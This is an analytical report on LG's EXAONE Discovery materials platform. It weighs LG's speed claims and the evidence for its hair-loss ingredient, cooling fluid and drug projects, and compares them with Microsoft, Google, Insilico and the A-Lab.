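LG's 2023 forecast is more relevant to a manufacturer because it covers research and development as a whole. But LG (2023) presented it as an expectation for the platform in general, so it does not describe the cosmetics project.

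In February 2026, LG gave a third figure, "dozens of times" faster, which is the only one in DigitalToday's report. If "dozens" means about 50, a 22-month search would take about two weeks. LG has therefore claimed gains of about 8 times in its forecast, and of perhaps 50 and about 670 times in 2026. All three could be true if they refer, respectively, to a whole project, the search for candidates and the screening step, but a reader who sees only the largest could easily apply it to the whole project.

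Suppose a 40-month project includes 22 months of reviewing candidates. If software cuts the review to one day, the project still takes about 18 months, so it is a little over twice as fast. Making the software ten times faster again would save less than a day. To reach its forecast of five months, LG would have to cut the remaining time by almost three quarters, mainly by making and testing fewer molecules. Whether it can do so depends on how accurate the predictions are.

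### How many of the selected molecules would work?

With a very long list, even an accurate filter selects mostly unsuitable molecules. Suppose that 1,000 of the 40 million substances would make good cosmetic ingredients, and that the software detects 90% of them and wrongly passes 0.1% of the rest. These figures are invented, because LG has not published its error rates.

The software finds 900 of the 1,000 good molecules. It also passes 0.1% of the other 39,999,000, or about 40,000. The shortlist has nearly 41,000 molecules, of which only one in 45 is good. At 250 syntheses a month, a laboratory would need more than 13 years to make them all.

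The result depends mainly on the share of unsuitable molecules that get through:

| Unsuitable molecules passed in error | False hits | True hits | Chance that a hit is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 400,000 | 900 | 1 in 445 |
| 0.1% | About 40,000 | 900 | 1 in 45 |
| 0.01% | About 4,000 | 900 | 1 in 5 |

The screen would still be very useful, because it would improve the odds of picking a good molecule at random about 900 times, from one in 40,000. If the laboratory made 50 molecules chosen at random from the shortlist, close to the "few dozen" syntheses in LG's forecast, it would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one good ingredient. To be 95% sure of finding one, it would need to make about 135. In practice, the chemists would start with the highest-scoring molecules, which should improve their chances further.

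However, an error rate of 0.1% is optimistic. Three independent checks that each wrongly pass a tenth of bad molecules would together pass 0.1%, but only of the molecules that should fail all three. If a molecule is toxic but has the right properties and is easy to synthesize, only the toxicity check should reject it, so it has a 10% chance of getting through. These near misses would make up much of the shortlist.

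The toxicity check may also be weaker than the example assumes. If the model is no better than Cho and colleagues' best on the Tox21 data, it would probably have to reject more than half of the harmless molecules to block 90% of the toxic ones, so the software could not keep 90% of the good ingredients. LG may have a better toxicity model for cosmetics but has not published results for one.

The example also shows why 420,000 candidates could be more impressive than 40 million. If chemists or a molecule generator had reduced the list to 420,000 while keeping all 1,000 good molecules, the same filter would pass 900 good ones and only about 420 bad ones, so about two out of three hits would work. If the shorter list were just a random sample of the longer one, it would contain about ten good molecules and the odds would stay at one in 45. The odds therefore depend on how LG chose the candidates,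 and it has given no details of this for either count.

### What an outsider would need to check the claim

LG could let others check most of the claim without revealing any valuable structures. They would need:

- the dates of the 22-month review, its method and the number of molecules it covered, or the calculation behind the figure if LG estimated it;
- where the 40 million substances came from, how many were duplicates and how they relate to the 420,000;
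- which computers LG used, and what work the one day included;
- the cut-off for each of the three checks and the number of molecules that passed it;
- laboratory results for every molecule that LG made from the shortlist, including the failures;
- the dates of the screen, the first synthesis, the main safety and performance tests, and the first sale.

The laboratory results would probably be the most informative. If LG made 50 of the selected molecules and 20 worked, the screen was excellent, whatever the 22 months refer to. If one worked, that is about what we would expect from the example.

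Finding out how many good molecules the software missed is harder. In the example, 100 of them are among nearly 40 million rejected ones, so a laboratory testing rejected molecules at random would have to make about 400,000 to find one. A cheaper test would be to take 200 cosmetic ingredients already known to work, check that none were in the models' training data, and add them to the list before the screen. If the software detects 90% of good molecules, about 180 should pass. Running LG's older method on the same list, with the same computers, would show how much of the gain in speed came from the new software and whether the new software is less accurate.

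## Which materials and drugs has it helped to produce?

By late 2026, EXAONE Discovery had helped LG produce two physical materials, an ingredient for hair-loss care and a cooling fluid for data centres. The Investor reported that LG displayed samples of both at the ICML conference in July. There is no good evidence that either has gone on sale. LG's battery and display projects are older but seem less advanced. Its main drug project is still at the design stage and may not use Discovery.

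| Project | Partner | Furthest stage reported | On sale by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhamsydil, for hair-loss care | LG Household & Health Care | Samples, and results shown at a scientific congress | Probably not |
| Immersion cooling fluid | GS Caltex | Samples | No sign of it |
| Light-emitting materials for screens | None named | Candidates under test in 2022 | No sign of it |
| Electrolyte for lithium-sulfur batteries | None named | A model to search for compounds in 2022 | No sign of it |
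| Obesity pill | D&D Pharmatech | Design of the molecules | No |

### Rhamsydil, the hair-loss ingredient

LG spells the name "Rhamsydil" in English. Asia Business Daily writes "Lamsidil" and Nam writes "ramsidil", but the partner, purpose and number of candidates are the same in each case.

Pattern hair loss is the most common kind of hair loss. A hair normally grows for several years, rests for a few months and falls out, and then the follicle starts another. In pattern hair loss, the growing phase becomes shorter each time, so the new hairs are shorter and thinner. In men, the main cause is dihydrotestosterone, a hormone that the body makes from testosterone using an enzyme. Finasteride, a prescription pill, blocks that enzyme. Minoxidil, which people usually rub into the scalp, lengthens the growing phase, although researchers still do not fully understand how.

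LG does not say in its announcements which of these processes Rhamsydil affects. The only clue is LG AI Research's statement that it works "without steroid-derived compounds". Finasteride has a steroid skeleton, so LG may have looked for a non-steroid molecule that acts on the same hormone. It may also just be reassuring customers who are wary of steroids. Minoxidil is not a steroid either, so the statement does not distinguish Rhamsydil from it.

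Discovery screened the list of more than 420,000 compounds. LG calls the winning compound, Rhamsydil, a "novel ingredient", which could mean either a molecule that nobody had made before or a known one that nobody had used on hair. The difference matters for judging the software, because finding a good molecule in a catalogue is easier than designing one, and chemists can often buy a catalogue compound instead of working out how to make it.

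It is also unclear how the software judged whether a compound would help hair. LG's published tests of its prediction methods concentrate on properties such as boiling point, solubility and toxicity. Predicting these would help LG reject unsuitable cosmetic ingredients, but a compound can be soluble and safe and still have no effect on hair follicles. Either Discovery used another model, trained on biological data, or scientists at LG Household & Health Care found the effect by testing the compounds that passed the software's screening. In the second case, "discovered by AI in one day" would understate the scientists' contribution.

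### The evidence that it works

LG AI Research says that Rhamsydil has shown "hair-loss prevention efficacy" and that the research was presented at the World Congress for Hair Research, but it does not say in which year. This was most likely the 14th congress, held in Seoul shortly before 15 June 2026, when L'Oréal described the event in a press release about its own work there (欧莱雅, 2026). LG's announcement followed about three weeks later.

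In its announcement, LG gave no measurements and did not say whether the tests involved people. "Efficacy" might mean that cells from hair follicles multiplied faster in a dish, that follicles kept alive in a laboratory grew for longer, or that volunteers lost less hair. Only the last would be of much use to a customer, because many compounds affect cells in a dish but cannot get through the skin of the scalp in useful amounts.

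A good human trial would give one group a tonic containing Rhamsydil and another group the same tonic without it, with neither group knowing which it had. The researchers would count the hairs in a small marked patch of scalp at the start and several months later. "Demonstrated efficacy" is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the trial. Suppose, as an invented example, the ingredient adds 5 hairs per square centimetre on average, and the change varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10. The researchers would need about 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 20 in each group, the chance would be about one in three.

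LG Household & Health Care has published more about a different hair ingredient than about Rhamsydil, but those results are not evidence for Rhamsydil. Asia Economy's *LG Household & Health Care Develops Ingredients to Promote Hair Growth* describes the other ingredient, a combination based on *Cnidium officinale*, a medicinal herb that the company has studied since 2009. The results, published in *Scientific Reports*, included a comparison with minoxidil in which the combination kept more hair in the growing phase.

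### Is Rhamsydil on sale?

According to LG, it was still preparing Rhamsydil for sale in July 2026, although Asia Business Daily called the ingredient "commercialized" that month and wrote that LG had unveiled "actual products". The Investor described the display as samples. LG's account is more credible because a company has no reason to play down a product that customers can already buy. "Actual products" may also be a loose translation of a Korean phrase for physical samples.

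Later coverage also suggests that Rhamsydil was not yet in shops. Han and Kim (2026), in *Shiny Hair, Thick and Lush*, describe a visit to LG Household & Health Care's laboratory on 29 July, three weeks after the conference. They do not mention Rhamsydil, although their article is about competition over hair ingredients. They describe a treatment from Dr. Groot, the company's hair-loss brand, that turns from liquid to cream on wet hair. They also name new ingredients from two rivals: Amorepacific's Tripeptide-132, which it developed by analysing more than 8,000 ingredients with AI and molecular modelling, and Aekyung's L-THP, which is already in an international dictionary of cosmetic ingredients. In September, Nam still described Rhamsydil as a substance that "could help" prevent hair loss.

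The claims LG can make about the ingredient will depend on where it sells it. According to Han and Kim, South Korea treats a product that claims to relieve hair loss as a functional cosmetic, a category between ordinary cosmetics and medicines. The same claim makes the product an over-the-counter drug in the United States, a quasi-drug in Japan and a special-use cosmetic in China, where the company also has to evaluate each product's efficacy.

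The American rules could be the most difficult for LG. Dr. Groot, the natural brand for Rhamsydil, was due to reach about 400 Sephora stores in the United States from August 2026. But a company that wants to sell a new ingredient there to prevent hair loss generally needs the same kind of approval as for a new drug, which requires large trials. LG could avoid this by claiming only that the product makes hair look fuller, but it would then have to give up the hair-loss claim for which it selected Rhamsydil.

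### The cooling fluid for data centres

GS Caltex and LG AI Research looked for a liquid in which data centres can submerge their servers. AI chips give off so much heat that fans struggle to remove it, and liquid carries heat away far better than air. A typical oil absorbs about 2.1 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree it warms. If the servers in one tank give off 100 kilowatts and the oil must warm by no more than 10 °C as it passes through, the pump has to move nearly 5 kilograms, or about 6 litres, every second.

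The liquid has to meet several requirements at once:

| Property | What the operator needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical conductivity | Almost none | The liquid touches live circuits |
| Dielectric constant | Low, close to that of air | A high value slows and distorts fast signals |
| Viscosity | Low | A thick liquid needs more pumping and removes heat less well |
| Flash point | High | Vapour from the liquid must not catch fire easily |
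| Melting or pour point | Low | The liquid must still flow in a cold building or during transport |
| Compatibility | No damage to plastics, rubber or glue | Servers stay submerged for years |

Water fails on the first two. Simple hydrocarbons do well on both, but improving one property often worsens another. Decane, a chain of ten carbon atoms, stays liquid down to about −30 °C and flows more easily than water, but its vapour can catch fire at 46 °C, which is within the range of a hot server tank. Hexadecane, with sixteen carbons, has a much safer flash point of about 135 °C, but it is three to four times as viscous as decane and freezes at 18 °C, so it could turn solid in an unheated warehouse. Chemists can improve the compromise by adding branches to the chain or including other kinds of atoms, but this creates far too many possible molecules to test by hand.

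GATE, LG's method for learning related properties together, seems well suited to this problem because it predicts many properties of one molecule. But in LG's published tests, it did worse than a single-property model on melting point and dielectric constant, and a later version lost accuracy on viscosity. A coolant depends on all three, so GS Caltex would need to measure the recommended molecules carefully before relying on the predictions.

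Discovery recommended the candidates. LG AI Research says the two companies "jointly developed" the fluid, but Asia Business Daily wrote in the same week that they were still co-developing it. Both could be true if the companies had made a fluid that worked in the laboratory but had not finished the commercial version. LG's July announcement gives no viscosity, flash point or other measurement and does not compare the fluid with existing coolants.

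That comparison would be especially useful because GS Caltex already sells an immersion coolant, which it launched under its Kixx brand in 2023. The new fluid has to be better or cheaper, and data centres buy coolant by the tankful, so price will matter a lot to them. A molecule with excellent predicted properties could still fail commercially if it took five reactions to make. Commercial coolants also usually contain additives that slow ageing, so the molecule Discovery recommended is probably only the main ingredient. The companies plan to work together on more materials, which suggests GS Caltex was satisfied with the project, but neither has announced a customer or a launch date.

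### Battery and display materials

LG's announcements suggest that it began using AI to look for battery materials before it started work on Rhamsydil. In December 2022, Moon, a reporter for Asia Economy, described an LG model for finding electrolytes for lithium-sulfur batteries. The electrolyte is the liquid that carries lithium ions between a battery's electrodes. According to Moon, lithium-sulfur batteries could have about five times the capacity of ordinary lithium-ion ones. That is roughly the theoretical advantage, but working cells achieve much less.

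The electrolyte is one of the main reasons. As the battery discharges, the sulfur forms compounds called lithium polysulfides, some of which dissolve in the liquid. These drift to the lithium electrode and react there, which reduces the battery's capacity each time. A good electrolyte should therefore dissolve the lithium salt that carries the current but very little of the polysulfides. This is hard because the polysulfides are lithium salts too. A model that could predict both solubilities would save chemists a lot of work. However, Moon does not name a compound that LG's model found or report a test in a battery.

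LG's next public example, at Discovery's launch in 2023, was a battery additive, but this was a software demonstration. In July 2026, LG AI Research listed battery materials among the fields where it was already applying the technology, again without an example. 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 임우형 LG AI연구원장 "AI 경쟁, 성능만으론 안돼…전문가 AI로 승부수*, reports that the laboratory has solved more than 100 industrial problems since 2020, including predicting how long batteries last and how much charge they hold. Those predictions help manufacturers of existing batteries but do not produce new materials.

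The display project had got a little further by 2022. LG wanted molecules that emit light efficiently in OLED screens, where each pixel makes its own light. The molecules must also give the right colour and survive thousands of hours of use, and blue is particularly difficult because it takes the most energy. Moon wrote that LG was checking highly promising candidates, so the project had moved beyond prediction. But LG's July 2026 list of uses includes semiconductor materials and not displays. LG may have left displays out for brevity, the affiliate concerned may prefer to keep its results secret, or the candidates may have failed.

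Secrecy makes this work hard to judge. Cosmetics companies advertise their ingredients, but battery and screen manufacturers rarely reveal which molecules they use. Without anyone outside the group knowing, an LG product could already contain a material that Discovery helped to produce. There is no evidence of this, though, and LG has been keen to publicise its other successes.

### The obesity pill with D&D Pharmatech

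The drug project is the newest and will take the longest. LG AI Research and D&D Pharmatech signed their agreement on 16 June 2026, and in August Kim reported that their first goal was an obesity tablet that limits muscle loss. People who take current obesity drugs lose muscle as well as fat. This is a particular concern for older patients, who may not regain the muscle.

Such a drug is difficult to make as a tablet because it will be a peptide, and the digestive system breaks down peptides much as it breaks down the protein in food. This is why most peptide drugs are injected. The companies are working on macrocyclic peptides, whose chains close into a ring. Digestive enzymes cut a ring less easily because it bends less and has no loose ends, which is where some of the enzymes cut. A macrocyclic peptide still has to get through the gut wall, and its closed shape makes it harder to design.

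The reason for using AI is again the number of possibilities, since the 20 standard amino acids can form about 10 trillion different chains of ten. LG's models will examine the structure of the drug's target in the body and design sequences that should bind to it. D&D Pharmatech will make and test them, turn the best into a tablet, and run the animal studies and clinical trials. LG AI Research says the test results will go back into the models to improve the next designs.

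Kim reported that design work had begun, but neither company has published a molecule or a test result. Even if the design goes well, the drug will need years of trials. To support the claim about muscle, the trials will have to measure body composition with scans, because a patient's weight alone does not show how much of the loss was fat.

This project probably does not involve EXAONE Discovery. LG's release on the agreement mentions Discovery only near the end, as another example of its research, and describes it as a platform for new materials. Jongseong Jang, who leads LG AI Research's Bio Intelligence Lab, attended the signing, but the prediction methods linked to Discovery come from its Materials Intelligence Lab. The two teams may share some tools, but a successful obesity pill would not by itself show that Discovery works.

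Kim also says the agreement is the first time LG AI Research has fully applied its own AI drug design to developing a new drug. LG has listed drug discovery among EXAONE's uses for years, but Kim's statement suggests that the earlier work was more limited.

### Medical models that are not Discovery

LG has several other medical models under the EXAONE name or close to it. They analyse patients or tumours, and LG does not present them as parts of Discovery:

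| Model | What it analyses | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Path | Microscope images of tissue | The likelihood of certain cancer mutations |
| Cancer Agentic AI | Tissue images, genetic data and drug responses | A proposed treatment plan |
| Neoantigen model | A patient's genes and the tumour's mutations | Targets for a personal cancer vaccine |

EXAONE Path is closer to medical use than any of LG's drug candidates, though it does not create drugs. In January 2026, NGeneBio, a Korean diagnostics company, obtained an exclusive licence to the part of EXAONE Path 2.0 that predicts mutations in the EGFR gene, which doctors use to choose drugs for lung cancer. Kim reports that NGeneBio has since started a clinical trial of its product. The software uses an ordinary tissue image to identify patients who are likely to have a mutation, and a laboratory test then confirms it. This could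 help patients get the right existing drug sooner.

LG is developing Cancer Agentic AI with Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. As with Rhamsydil, estimates vary of how much time it is supposed to save. LG AI Research wrote in June that the system could cut tissue analysis from more than two weeks to near real time, while 장 reported in September that the aim was to cut more than four weeks to about a day. The two estimates may cover different parts of the process.

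The neoantigen model dates from 2022. Neoantigens are fragments of mutated protein that mark a cancer cell as foreign, and a vaccine containing the right ones can train the immune system to attack the tumour. A tumour may have hundreds of mutations but only a few useful fragments, and the model is designed to identify them. LG said then that the model outperformed others, and Moon reported the claim without figures.

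LG Chem plans to bring a personalised mRNA cancer vaccine into clinical development in 2029, according to Edaily's *LG화학, AI로 신약 찾고 환자 고른다…2029년 항암백신 임상 추진* (2026). The company intends to use AI in developing the vaccine and in choosing patients for its drug trials. The model announced in 2022 would be an obvious starting point for the vaccine.

### Who will test the next candidates?

LG has recently made two plans to get more of Discovery's predictions tested, the first of which relies on outside chemists. 구 (2026), in *AI가 신물질 찾고 과학자가 검증”…화학硏·LG, 연구개발 혁신 맞손*, reports that the Korea Research Institute of Chemical Technology, a government-funded laboratory, signed a memorandum of understanding with LG AI Research on 11 November 2026. The institute plans to use Discovery in its own research, test the candidates experimentally and use the results to improve the model. They will also develop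 an AI research assistant and work on common formats for research data, ahead of a Korean law on such data that takes effect in June 2027.

This could provide the best independent evidence about Discovery, because a public institute has less reason than an LG affiliate to hide failures. But a memorandum is usually a statement of intent. 구 says the institute will "explore" the testing arrangement, and mentions no specific material, budget or commitment to publish. Woohyung Lim, the co-head of LG AI Research, said at the signing that an AI's candidates are valuable only once experiments confirm them, and that LG hoped to raise the success rate as well as the speed. LG would have to disclose its current success rate to show that it had improved.

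The second plan is the autonomous laboratory that LG announced on 14 September 2026. It would automate most of the cycle that chemists now carry out by hand:

| Step | Who does it in an ordinary laboratory | Who would do it in LG's |
|---|---|---|
| Choose or design a molecule | Chemists, with or without Discovery | Discovery |
| Predict how the synthesis will turn out | Chemists, from experience | An AI model trained for materials development |
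| Make the molecule | Chemists | Robot arms and automated equipment |
| Measure it | Chemists | Automated equipment |
| Learn from the result and plan the next experiment | Chemists | AI |
| Decide which material to develop further | Researchers and managers | Researchers and managers |

LG wants the laboratory to run 24 hours a day, but that alone may only roughly double the pace of a single line of experiments. Suppose a reaction takes 12 hours, and purifying and measuring the product takes another 6. Robots running one set of equipment without a break could complete about nine cycles a week, while a chemist who starts each reaction in the evening and does the rest the next day could complete four or five. Robots would help much more if they ran dozens of reactions side by side, but LG has not said how many its laboratory will handle.

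Robots could also produce better data for the models. Chemists tend to record their successes more carefully than their failures, and two people may carry out the same step slightly differently. Automated equipment can log every temperature and failed reaction in the same way. For a property with only a few hundred measurements, a few hundred consistent new ones could noticeably improve the predictions.

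In September the laboratory was still a plan, so it played no part in finding Rhamsydil or the cooling fluid. It would best suit LG projects that rely on quick tests. A robot can measure a coolant's viscosity in minutes, and the result can guide another experiment the same day. But testing whether cables crack in the coolant would still take months, and a hair tonic trial would still have to last long enough for hair to grow.

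## How do its results compare with those of other AI discovery systems?

By late 2026, the public evidence for EXAONE Discovery's results was about as strong as Microsoft's for a similar platform, and weaker than Google's for its AI Co-Scientist. Insilico Medicine had more evidence than any of the three. The biotechnology company used AI to design a lung drug called rentosertib and has tested it in a randomised trial.

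Software can easily predict that millions of molecules will be useful, so a prediction alone is weak evidence. Synthesising a sample shows that the molecule can be made. A test by an outside laboratory gives independent evidence of whether it works, and a drug then needs trials in people. None of the materials and drugs described here appears to be on sale yet for the use the AI suggested.

### Microsoft's data-centre coolant

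Microsoft, like LG and GS Caltex, has used AI to look for an immersion coolant for data centres. Its platform, Microsoft Discovery, coordinates AI agents that search the literature, propose candidates and run simulations. Microsoft's *Transforming R&D with agentic AI* (2025) announced that its researchers had found a coolant in about 200 hours. They wanted one without PFAS, a family of fluorine compounds that break down extremely slowly and that regulators increasingly restrict.

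In VentureBeat's *Microsoft just launched an AI that discovered a new chemical*, Microsoft vice president Jason Zander says the search covered 367,000 candidates. A partner then synthesised the coolant in just under four months. Microsoft said it had tested some of the main properties and they matched the predictions. It also demonstrated the coolant on a graphics processor running a video game.

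Microsoft's 200-hour screening took just over eight days, less than a tenth of the time needed to get a sample, so faster screening could have saved little more than a week.

LG's screen for the hair-loss ingredient Rhamsydil covered 420,000 compounds in a day, nearly ten times as many per hour as Microsoft's. This doesn't show that LG's software is better, because the two companies were looking for different things. Microsoft also used high-performance computers to run simulations, which usually need far more computing per molecule than a property predictor.

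Microsoft has published slightly more evidence for its coolant than LG has for the GS Caltex fluid, because it says it compared measurements with predictions. However, its announcement doesn't give the measurements or name the molecule. The video game demonstration is an easy test. Hobbyists have cooled gaming computers in ordinary mineral oil, and a short demonstration can't show whether a liquid will damage cables over several years. Zander told VentureBeat that immersion cooling was 60 to 90% more efficient than air cooling, but that figure came from a prototype he had worked on eight years earlier.

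The coolant doesn't seem to have advanced much since then. Microsoft still called it a prototype in a 2026 post and gave no new test results.

Microsoft's battery research has a better arrangement for checking results. Microsoft (2026), which announced the platform's general availability on 2 June, describes a project with David Kwabi's group at Yale on molecules for flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of liquid. The software proposed molecules and follow-up experiments, while the Yale scientists led all the measurements and checked the software's interpretation of them. Because Yale is a partner in the project, the test isn't fully independent, but the arrangement resembles the one LG and the Korea Research Institute of Chemical Technology plan to use.

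Other companies have also started using Microsoft Discovery. Paoli (2026), in *Microsoft Discovery Platform Brings Agentic AI to Scientific Research*, reports that the chemicals company Syensqo is using AI agents in its work on heat-transfer fluids for chip factories, but does not mention a finished fluid.

### Google's drug hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist mainly proposes ideas for experiments, whereas Discovery also designs molecules. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents built on Google's Gemini model. Some agents generate hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament ranks the hypotheses by comparing two at a time. The system then revises the best ones and repeats the process. *Nature* published the work in May 2026.

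In the main test, the researchers looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They gave the system a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and cancer specialists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates to test on cells. Three reduced the cells' survival, and the other two, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate, had little or no effect.

The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Specialists chose three, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for the non-leukaemia cells used as a control. But two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, which is more than enough to harm the control cells, so KIRA6 looks promising for only some forms of the disease.

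Four of the eight drugs worked in at least some cells. Specialists chose the eight from longer lists, so this isn't the software's success rate. To measure how much the software helped, the researchers would also have needed to test drugs that specialists had picked without it.

Google's system also proposed seven drug combinations. Five were synergistic in one type of leukaemia cell, meaning the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict. Three were synergistic in another type, and only two were synergistic in both.

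Drugs that work on cells in a dish often fail in patients. Binimetinib, one of the three drugs that worked in the first group, had shown limited benefit on its own in a trial with patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested trying it in newly diagnosed patients instead, which is reasonable but still needs a trial.

In a separate project on liver scarring, the system proposed three biological targets. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown in a laboratory, without poisoning the cells. American regulators have already approved one of these drugs, vorinostat, for a cancer. In a third project, the system took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. Its top hypothesis matched a result that scientists at Imperial College London had not yet published.

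Scientists from Stanford and Imperial who worked on the liver and bacteria projects also co-wrote the paper, so their checks were not fully independent. Still, Gottweis and colleagues published doses, cell types and failures, which lets other laboratories repeat the tests. LG has published nothing as detailed about Rhamsydil.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced in May that individual researchers would get access through an experimental tool, and that organisations including the drug company Daiichi Sankyo were trying a business version. Google has since also moved into materials. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated reactor to find a safer way of making MXenes, which are extremely thin layered materials. The reactor produced a layered material with "key structural similarities",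 but these do not confirm that it was the intended compound.

### Rentosertib's trial in patients

Rentosertib has the strongest evidence of any candidate in this comparison. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease with no known cause in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK that promotes scarring, and to generate a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico went from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical development in about 18 months. It also describes a first safety trial in 78 healthy people.

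The next trial, phase 2a, enrolled 71 adults with the disease in China. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the researchers randomly assigned them to take a placebo or one of three doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Patients also continued with their usual medicines. The main aim was to check safety. Side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium, but the review describes them as rare.

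The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It normally falls as the disease gets worse. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group, a difference of about 119 ml.

That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people. If the change varied between patients with an assumed standard deviation of 200 ml, the margin of error on the difference would be about 130 ml either way, so the difference could be due to chance. The 60 mg group's result may also overstate the drug's effect, because it is one of three doses. Twelve weeks is also a short time for a disease that develops over years.

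A larger trial should settle much of this. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the first patient a dose in phase III, normally the stage before a company asks for approval. It calls this the world's first phase III trial of a drug developed with generative AI. LG and D&D Pharmatech are still designing the molecule for their obesity pill.

Even a successful phase III trial would mainly show that rentosertib works. It wouldn't show that chemists without AI would have failed or taken longer, because nobody ran the same project without AI. It would also provide little evidence about other AI methods. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* similarly treats the drug's progress as support for the methods Insilico used, not for a different way of modelling proteins.

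### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a material is new. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2023) describes its first results. Over 17 days, the lab's robots tried to make 58 inorganic compounds that computers had predicted to be stable. They mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns, which depend on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. The paper reported 41 new compounds.

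Another group of chemists, led by Leeman, soon re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the group's reasons. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which the atoms were disordered, and earlier researchers had reported most of the rest.

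Disorder is easy to miss. Suppose a computer predicts a crystal in which two metals alternate like the squares on a chessboard. In the real product, the metal atoms might occupy the same places but with the two kinds mixed at random. Its X-ray pattern would look much the same, but would lack a few lines, often faint, that only the alternating arrangement produces. Software that compares the pattern only with the predicted crystal may accept the product as a match. To check properly, a chemist has to compare the pattern with both the ordered and the disordered versions.

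Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team replied in *Author Correction*, published in 2026, that they had re-analysed the patterns by hand and that outside reviewers had assessed the work. They removed one compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, for a new total of 36 out of 57. They also said they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The article's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

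This doesn't fully resolve the disagreement over identity, because the team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman's group considers it a different material. But the team largely gave way on novelty. The figure of 36 is the number of times the laboratory made what it was aiming for, not the number of discoveries, and it is a respectable result for robots working with little help.

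Di Gianluca and colleagues had the same problem even though they knew about the dispute. They tried to make 34 compounds from databases of predictions, and only three were both new and arranged as predicted. Ten were disordered. The team learned only through a more thorough literature search that chemists had already reported three others. One of those three was listed in the main database of known crystal structures, but the prediction database had labelled it "theoretical".

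A material may be called novel because it is absent from a model's training data, from a database or from the whole published literature. Only the last makes it new to science, so anyone who calls a material novel needs to specify which they mean. LG doesn't do this when it calls Rhamsydil novel.

Disorder of this kind is a problem with crystals, so it matters less for Rhamsydil. Chemists have good methods for working out the structure of a small organic molecule. The greater risk is that someone has already described the molecule, perhaps only in a drawing or as one of thousands of possibilities in a patent. LG's molecule reader could help with drawings, though it sometimes misses or misreads them. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Google's system may miss earlier work behind paywalls because it relies on open-access papers.

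### Why a ranking would mean little

The table shows the best public evidence for each system:

| System | Task | Strongest evidence by late 2026 | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Discovery | Hair-loss ingredient and coolant | Samples of both; hair results presented at a congress | LG and its partners |
| Microsoft Discovery | Coolant without PFAS | Prototype with some properties tested | Microsoft; an unnamed partner made the sample |
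| Google's Co-Scientist | New uses for drugs and new drug targets | Tests on cells and organoids | Scientists working with Google; peer review at *Nature* |
| Insilico's AI | Lung drug, rentosertib | Randomised trial in 71 patients | Trial researchers; peer review at *Nature Medicine* |
| A-Lab | Making predicted inorganic compounds | 36 of 57 targets made | Its own team, with outside reviewers; critics dispute the novelty |

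Insilico's evidence is the most advanced, but this doesn't mean its software is the best, because the systems had different tasks. A coolant doesn't need a trial in patients, and the equivalent test would be several years in a working data centre. Google's researchers began largely with existing drugs, so they could test their ideas without inventing a molecule. The A-Lab had to make its compounds but didn't have to find a use for them.

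Success rates are just as hard to compare, because they depend heavily on the task. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds by staying within a family that chemists understand well. Another team tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides, and none formed. Both teams calculated which compounds should be stable, so the difference may have come more from the chemistry than the software.

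Only the two coolants here would allow a fairly direct comparison. An outside laboratory could measure the viscosity, flash point and dielectric constant of both, and of a coolant already on the market, and compare each result with the software's prediction. It could then soak the same cables and seals in all three hot liquids for several months. Neither LG nor Microsoft has announced such a test.
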